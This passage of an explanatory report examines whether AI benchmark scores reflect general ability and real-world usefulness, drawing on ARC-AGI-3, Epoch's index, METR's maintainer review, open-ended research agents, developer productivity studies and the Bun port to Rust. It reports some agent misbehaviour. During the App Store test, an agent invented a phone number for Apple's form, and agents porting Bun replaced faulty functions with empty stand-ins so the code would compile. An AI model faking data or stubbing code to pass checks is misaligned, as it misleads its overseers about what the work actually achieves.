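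Other developers soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and, in November, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. Some of these may be Provider Adapter results, so they may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%. Several smaller or cheaper models from the same two months scored below 6%.

### Whether the gains extend to other games

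ARC-AGI-3's format had been public for months when these models came out, so their developers could have trained them on similar games. Keeping the test games hidden protects against memorised answers but not against this kind of training. The foundation therefore made the hidden games different from the public ones, though both use the same grid, controls and scoring.

A different set of unfamiliar games is a better check. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with two other models, and its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move in a game with common mechanics, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

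Ning says this pattern fits training on similar games, but results on Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. A single game in which the newer model did worse is also weak evidence, because agents' results vary so much between runs. The small overall gain is more informative, and suggests that ARC-AGI-3 overstated how much Opus 5 had improved at unfamiliar games in general, though two benchmarks with different scoring rules wouldn't necessarily show equal gains.

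Researchers also disagree about which ability limits performance on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation designed it to test reasoning and takes Opus 4.6's success with the Duke scaffold as evidence that models can perceive the grid well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, limits performance. People see the grid as a picture, while a model may have to read it as rows of numbers. If perception is the main obstacle, a model could gain many points by reading grids better, without improving at exploring or planning. Giving the same model the same games in several visual formats would help settle this.

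### Why scores on different tests rise together

ARC-AGI-3 is one of many benchmarks on which scores have risen quickly. If models that improve on one test also improve on most others, a single general ability might explain all the gains. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, described by Ho, Denain and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), summarises scores on that assumption. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. The predicted score is

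score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the available results together, so models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough tests overlap. Only the differences between capability and difficulty matter, so Epoch fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

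Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 155, both with a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 88% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. A model with a capability of 160 should score 98% and 73%. The index can therefore keep measuring progress after the easier benchmark has become almost useless.

If one number predicts results on many different tests, including tests that Epoch didn't use to calculate it, that is some evidence for a common factor. But the formula assumes a common factor, and it produces a capability value even for a model with a very uneven profile, so the errors in its predictions are as important as the index itself.

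Scores could also rise together because developers train for the same popular tests. Suppose mathematics and web browsing require completely unrelated abilities, but developers work on both, and scores on each rise by 10 points a year. Models also differ from this trend by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points on each test. If their release dates are spread evenly over three years, the dates account for a variance of 30² ÷ 12 = 75, and chance accounts for 9. The correlation between the two scores is then

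75 ÷ (75 + 9) = 0.89.

Among models released in the same month, it would be zero. A strong correlation across several years is therefore consistent with two unrelated abilities.

The ARC Prize Foundation suggested a more specific shared cause when it released ARC-AGI-3. It argued that reasoning models do well in fields where they have enough background knowledge and a computer can check their answers exactly. Programming and mathematics both fit, as do many benchmarks, because automatic grading is cheap. If developers improve models mainly on work that a computer can grade, scores will rise together on the kinds of tests that are easiest to make.

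Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no finite set of tasks can stand for general ability, because someone has to choose the tasks, and the choice reflects what is available and what the designers consider important. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks had vague or disputed definitions of what they measured, and only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Both papers show why a large number of benchmarks isn't the same as a broad sample of abilities, though neither shows that shared training targets caused the rise in scores.

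Recent ARC results are difficult to explain by a single ability. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3% and 97.46%. Under Epoch's formula, a single capability could produce these scores only if the slope of ARC-AGI-3 were eight or nine times that of ARC-AGI-2. A slope that steep is possible, because ARC Prize finds that leading models tend either to understand a game and play it efficiently or not to understand it at all. But a difference in harness or more training on interactive games could also explain the gap on ARC-AGI-3.

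Several kinds of evidence would help to separate a common ability from shared training targets:

- **Models released at about the same time.** If those that do better on one test also do better on unrelated ones, the general upward trend can't be the reason. Differences in spending still could be, since a rich developer can train for everything at once.
- **New tests in neglected fields.** Evaluators could write these after a model's release and predict its scores from the index. If the common ability is real, the predictions should be about right. If developers had mainly trained for known tests, the model should do worse than predicted, and later models should improve quickly once the test is public.
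- **Training experiments.** A developer could train one copy of a model on interactive games and another on something else, using equal computation, then compare them on tasks unrelated to either. This is the most direct test of whether the gains transfer, but outsiders can't run it on closed models.

Tests of whether benchmark gains carry over to real work can also help, because employers' problems are harder to anticipate than a public format.

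### Whether the same system took every test

A claim that a system is general also requires the same system to have taken all the tests. On HAL, almost every benchmark has its own scaffold, so GPT-5's scores on different benchmarks come from several different agents that use the same model. An index that combines published scores can have the same problem.

Kapoor and colleagues built a generalist scaffold, which uses the same general-purpose tools and prompts for every benchmark, and compared it with task-specific scaffolds on two benchmarks. The task-specific scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small subset of the software-repair benchmark. The generalist scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

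If the two scaffolds were equally good and the runs were independent, one of them would win at least 9 of 12 about 15% of the time and at least 11 of 12 less than 1% of the time. The evidence that specialisation helped is therefore much stronger for software repair. In both cases, part of the task-specific score may reflect what the scaffold's designers knew about the benchmark. A scaffold built with that knowledge, like STeP's prepared policies, can suit a buyer with one kind of task, but the generalist's lower score is more relevant to a claim about general ability.

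A general-purpose scaffold isn't always worse, though. In the later comparison on CORE-Bench Hard, three of four Claude models did better in Claude Code, a general coding scaffold, than in CORE-Agent. The generalist's weak results may therefore be due as much to that particular scaffold as to generality itself.

Researchers have also begun to test scaffolds across unfamiliar environments. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares them on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and on 106 targets in AGI Maze, another interactive benchmark. The two scores look similar but aren't equivalent, because the AGI Maze score compares the agent with 70% of the benchmark's step limit instead of a measured human baseline. An agent could therefore score 100 on AGI Maze and still need more moves than a person.

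## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

A company that buys an agent needs it to be useful, not generally intelligent. Benchmark scores can be misleading even about usefulness, because benchmark tasks differ from most work. Some differences make agents look more useful than they are, and others make them look less useful.

### How benchmark tasks differ from most work

| On a benchmark | In most work | As a guide to usefulness, the score is |
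|---|---|---|
| The instructions state the goal | People have to work out what they want, and may change their minds | Too high |
| A program checks the result | Colleagues also judge its quality and whether it fits with their own work | Usually too high |
| A mistake only loses a point | A mistake can delete data or cost a customer money | Too high |
| The agent works alone | People answer its questions and correct its mistakes | Too low |
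| A blocked login or a crashed tool can end the run | Someone removes the obstacle | Too low |
| The budget per task is small, because there are hundreds of tasks | A valuable task may justify spending far more | Too low |

Harmful mistakes can outweigh a high success rate. Suppose an agent completes 95% of tasks and saves $20 each time, but causes $500 of damage when it fails. On average it saves $19 and causes $25 of damage per task, so its owner would be better off without it. If a person could catch most of the failures in a few seconds, the same agent would be well worth using.

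Training on benchmark tasks adds to the overestimate. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on. The net result of these effects depends on the kind of work, so researchers have started to measure them.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

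METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) replaces the automatic grader with human reviewers. Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The tasks came from three Python projects and the patches from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

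Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore adjusted the agents' results:

adjusted rate = share of tasks with an accepted patch ÷ 0.68.

An agent whose patches were accepted on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points lower than the automatic grader's scores. Even after the adjustment, the projects would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests.

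The size of the gap is less certain than METR's error margins suggest, because METR calculated them as if the 68% were exact. That figure comes from 47 human patches and is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so the 50% in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. The human patches also had an advantage, because their authors could usually revise them after feedback, while the agents had a single attempt. METR doesn't claim that agents can't satisfy a maintainer, and expects better prompting to solve many of the problems.

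Some of the rejected patches only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which an agent could probably fix if asked. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem, so the tests had missed a real fault.

METR also found that scores from the automatic grader rose 9.6 points a year faster than the rate of acceptance by maintainers. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the difference was much smaller, and far from statistically significant, among models that had set records. Benchmark scores can also miss progress. The main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

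### Open-ended research

Research is harder to grade than software repair because there may be no test that a good answer has to pass. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that the data given to a certain kind of model had changed since its training. The agents couldn't look up the findings. In what the researchers call a shadow evaluation, an author of each original paper, one of the people who knew the question best, reviewed the agent's paper as a conference submission.

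Claude Opus 4.8, running in the OpenClaw scaffold, had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget for each question. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable versions, but they didn't help with the engineering. The agents did better than expected. Of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand, 9 had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

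The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas similar to the authors', but abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other tried several ways of detecting changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method could work. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

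More time would probably not have helped much. The agents left more than half of their model budgets unspent, and they responded to AI reviewers' criticism of their drafts by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach. In a further test on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex scaffold used up its $3,000 in just over two days but still made many of the same mistakes.

The reviewers had their own preferred approach and knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study. However, AI reviewers found many of the same faults, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which is enough for rejection without review. More importantly, no human researcher attempted the same questions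 in six days. The original researchers had spent months on them, so the study doesn't show how the agents compare with a person who has equally little time.

### Why some studies use only a few tasks

Kapoor and colleagues call studies like this open-world evaluations. They use long, realistic tasks, let people help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and rely on close reading of the logs. Long tasks are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. In one earlier example, having agents write a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run) cost about $20,000. Estimating average performance requires a large sample, but a single success can show what an agent is capable of. Helping an agent past a login problem is also practical in one run, but not in hundreds.

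For their own first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of where its login details were. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for $25 of this, and the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied.

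A pass-or-fail grader would have recorded only a success. The logs also show that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, and that it found a way to cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour without being told to. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch does nothing, so a real-world check isn't necessarily stricter than a benchmark's grader.

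*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that reading a few logs closely is worth more than paying for extra runs. This is true for finding out why an agent failed or whether it did something dangerous before succeeding. But a few logs can't show how often either happens.

### What happened to developers' output

Studies of people who use AI at work include the help and corrections that benchmarks leave out. Their results vary widely. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI, even though the best models could already complete 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. More recent studies of newer tools mostly find large increases in output.

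In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company announced a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer had almost doubled by the tenth month after the announcement.

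To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and adjusted for changes over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. For example, if new users went from 10 to 14 pull requests a month and the others from 10 to 11, the estimated gain would be 1.4 ÷ 1.1 − 1, or 27%. The researchers estimated a gain of about 12% when a developer started using AI, which grew with experience. With strict controls for company-wide changes, output reached 1.5 times its earlier level.

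Developers can raise their pull request count by splitting work into smaller pieces, and this count was the company's official target. But the pull requests got larger, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. Workload is harder to rule out as an explanation, because developers chose when and how much to use AI. Someone with a lot of code to write that month may have used it more, in which case part of the extra output would have happened anyway. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, and the researchers consider its results closer to an upper bound than to an average.

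With more code to review, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of later fixes, which is reassuring. But these measures only capture faults that someone noticed, and lighter review may leave more faults unnoticed.

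A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that the gains shrink as code gets closer to the people who use it. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of code-completion tools, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work on their own.

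| Measure | Level after adoption (1 = without the tools) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps grew in most of them after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any.

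### Why coding can rise more than releases

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that having more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, is

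output = ((code^−3 + human work^−3) ÷ 2)^(−1/3),

where everything starts at 1 and the exponent comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If the amount of code rises to 2.8 and human work stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it to just 1.26. But if people also did 50% more work, output would reach 1.80.

The estimate of 0.25 comes from the same pattern that the model is meant to explain, so the good fit isn't independent evidence of a bottleneck. The study by He and colleagues does provide such evidence, because it found that the load on reviewers doubled. However, the company they studied still merged almost twice as many pull requests per developer, partly by leaving more of the review to software. A bottleneck may therefore be temporary, although removing it can lower quality.

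The measures could also diverge for other reasons. AI tools may write longer code or save their work more often, so the increases in lines and commits may overstate how much useful work they do. The number of releases may understate it, because each release may contain more features than before. Developers may also adopt a tool when they start a new project, which involves a lot of coding long before there is anything to release. Demirer and colleagues tried to limit this by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by running the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI.

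The figures for app use are harder still to interpret, because the new apps may be worse or people may need more time to find them, and the researchers say they can't tell which from their data. Their study also leaves out most of the software companies write for their own use, which may be valuable without ever appearing in an app store.

### The port of Bun to Rust

Agents have also completed some very large real tasks. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, many of them running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at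 least two others checked it for faults.

The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year by hand, which works out to $55,000 per engineer-year, not counting his own time. Nobody did the same job by hand to test that estimate. He says that without AI the team would have kept fixing bugs in the old version.

Sumner supervised closely. He spent about three hours planning the port with Claude, tried the method on three files first and monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. Early on, some of them ran commands that disrupted one another's work. When he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins until he changed the instructions. The port is therefore evidence of what agents can do when supervised by an expert who knows the software. Someone less familiar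 with Bun might have missed these problems.

The task was also more like a benchmark than most work is. The new version had to behave like the old one, and Bun already had an automated test suite that made over a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. Together with the failed research papers, this suggests that having to decide what a good result would be holds agents back more than the size of a task does. Even so, the tests missed at least 19 new bugs, which the team has since fixed.

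Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the result. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and concluded that the Rust version is in widespread use. This supports part of Sumner's account, but doesn't confirm the cost or how much of the work people did. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* relies on Sumner for its description of the steps, but gives the number of compiler errors as 1,600, where he gives 16,000.

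We also can't infer from this success how often projects like it fail, because people are less likely to write about a port they had to abandon. Kapoor and colleagues write that accounts of such large projects often come only from the people who ran them.

### What realistic studies give up

Results from one or two tasks are weak evidence of an agent's success rate. An agent that could answer half of all research questions like the two in the study by Kirgis and colleagues would still fail both a quarter of the time. A single success could also come from an agent that usually fails. Results can easily differ more between runs than between agents, so these studies are a poor basis for a leaderboard.

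These studies also take a lot of expert time. Reviewing a research paper in depth takes days, and few people know the subject well enough to do it. For this reason, Kirgis and colleagues could study only two questions. The maintainer study needed only four reviewers for 296 patches, but the tasks were small. The human-written patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in an earlier METR study of harder tasks.

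Repeating a realistic study exactly may be impossible. One of the two research papers is now public, so a future agent could find its answer online, and Apple could change its app review process at any time. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs for the iPhone app, which lets others check their interpretation but not whether another run would end the same way.

The models in a study may be old by the time it comes out. METR published the maintainer study in March 2026, about six months after the release of the newest model it tested. Kirgis and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 and were already planning to test Opus 5 when they published. They couldn't use Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. These delays matter more for failures than for successes. If an agent has published an app, later agents can probably do it too, but if an agent has failed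 at research, the next model may succeed.

Evaluators could avoid some of these problems by keeping a fixed benchmark and having experts review a random sample of the work that passes. Then

share of tasks with acceptable work = pass rate × share of passing work that experts accept.

Suppose two agents both pass 80% of the tests, but reviewers accept 40% of the first agent's passing work and 70% of the second's. The first produces acceptable work on 32% of tasks and the second on 56%. Reviewing 100 results from each would show that this difference isn't due to chance. Such a review wouldn't account for unclear goals or the help people give agents, but evaluators could repeat it for every new model.
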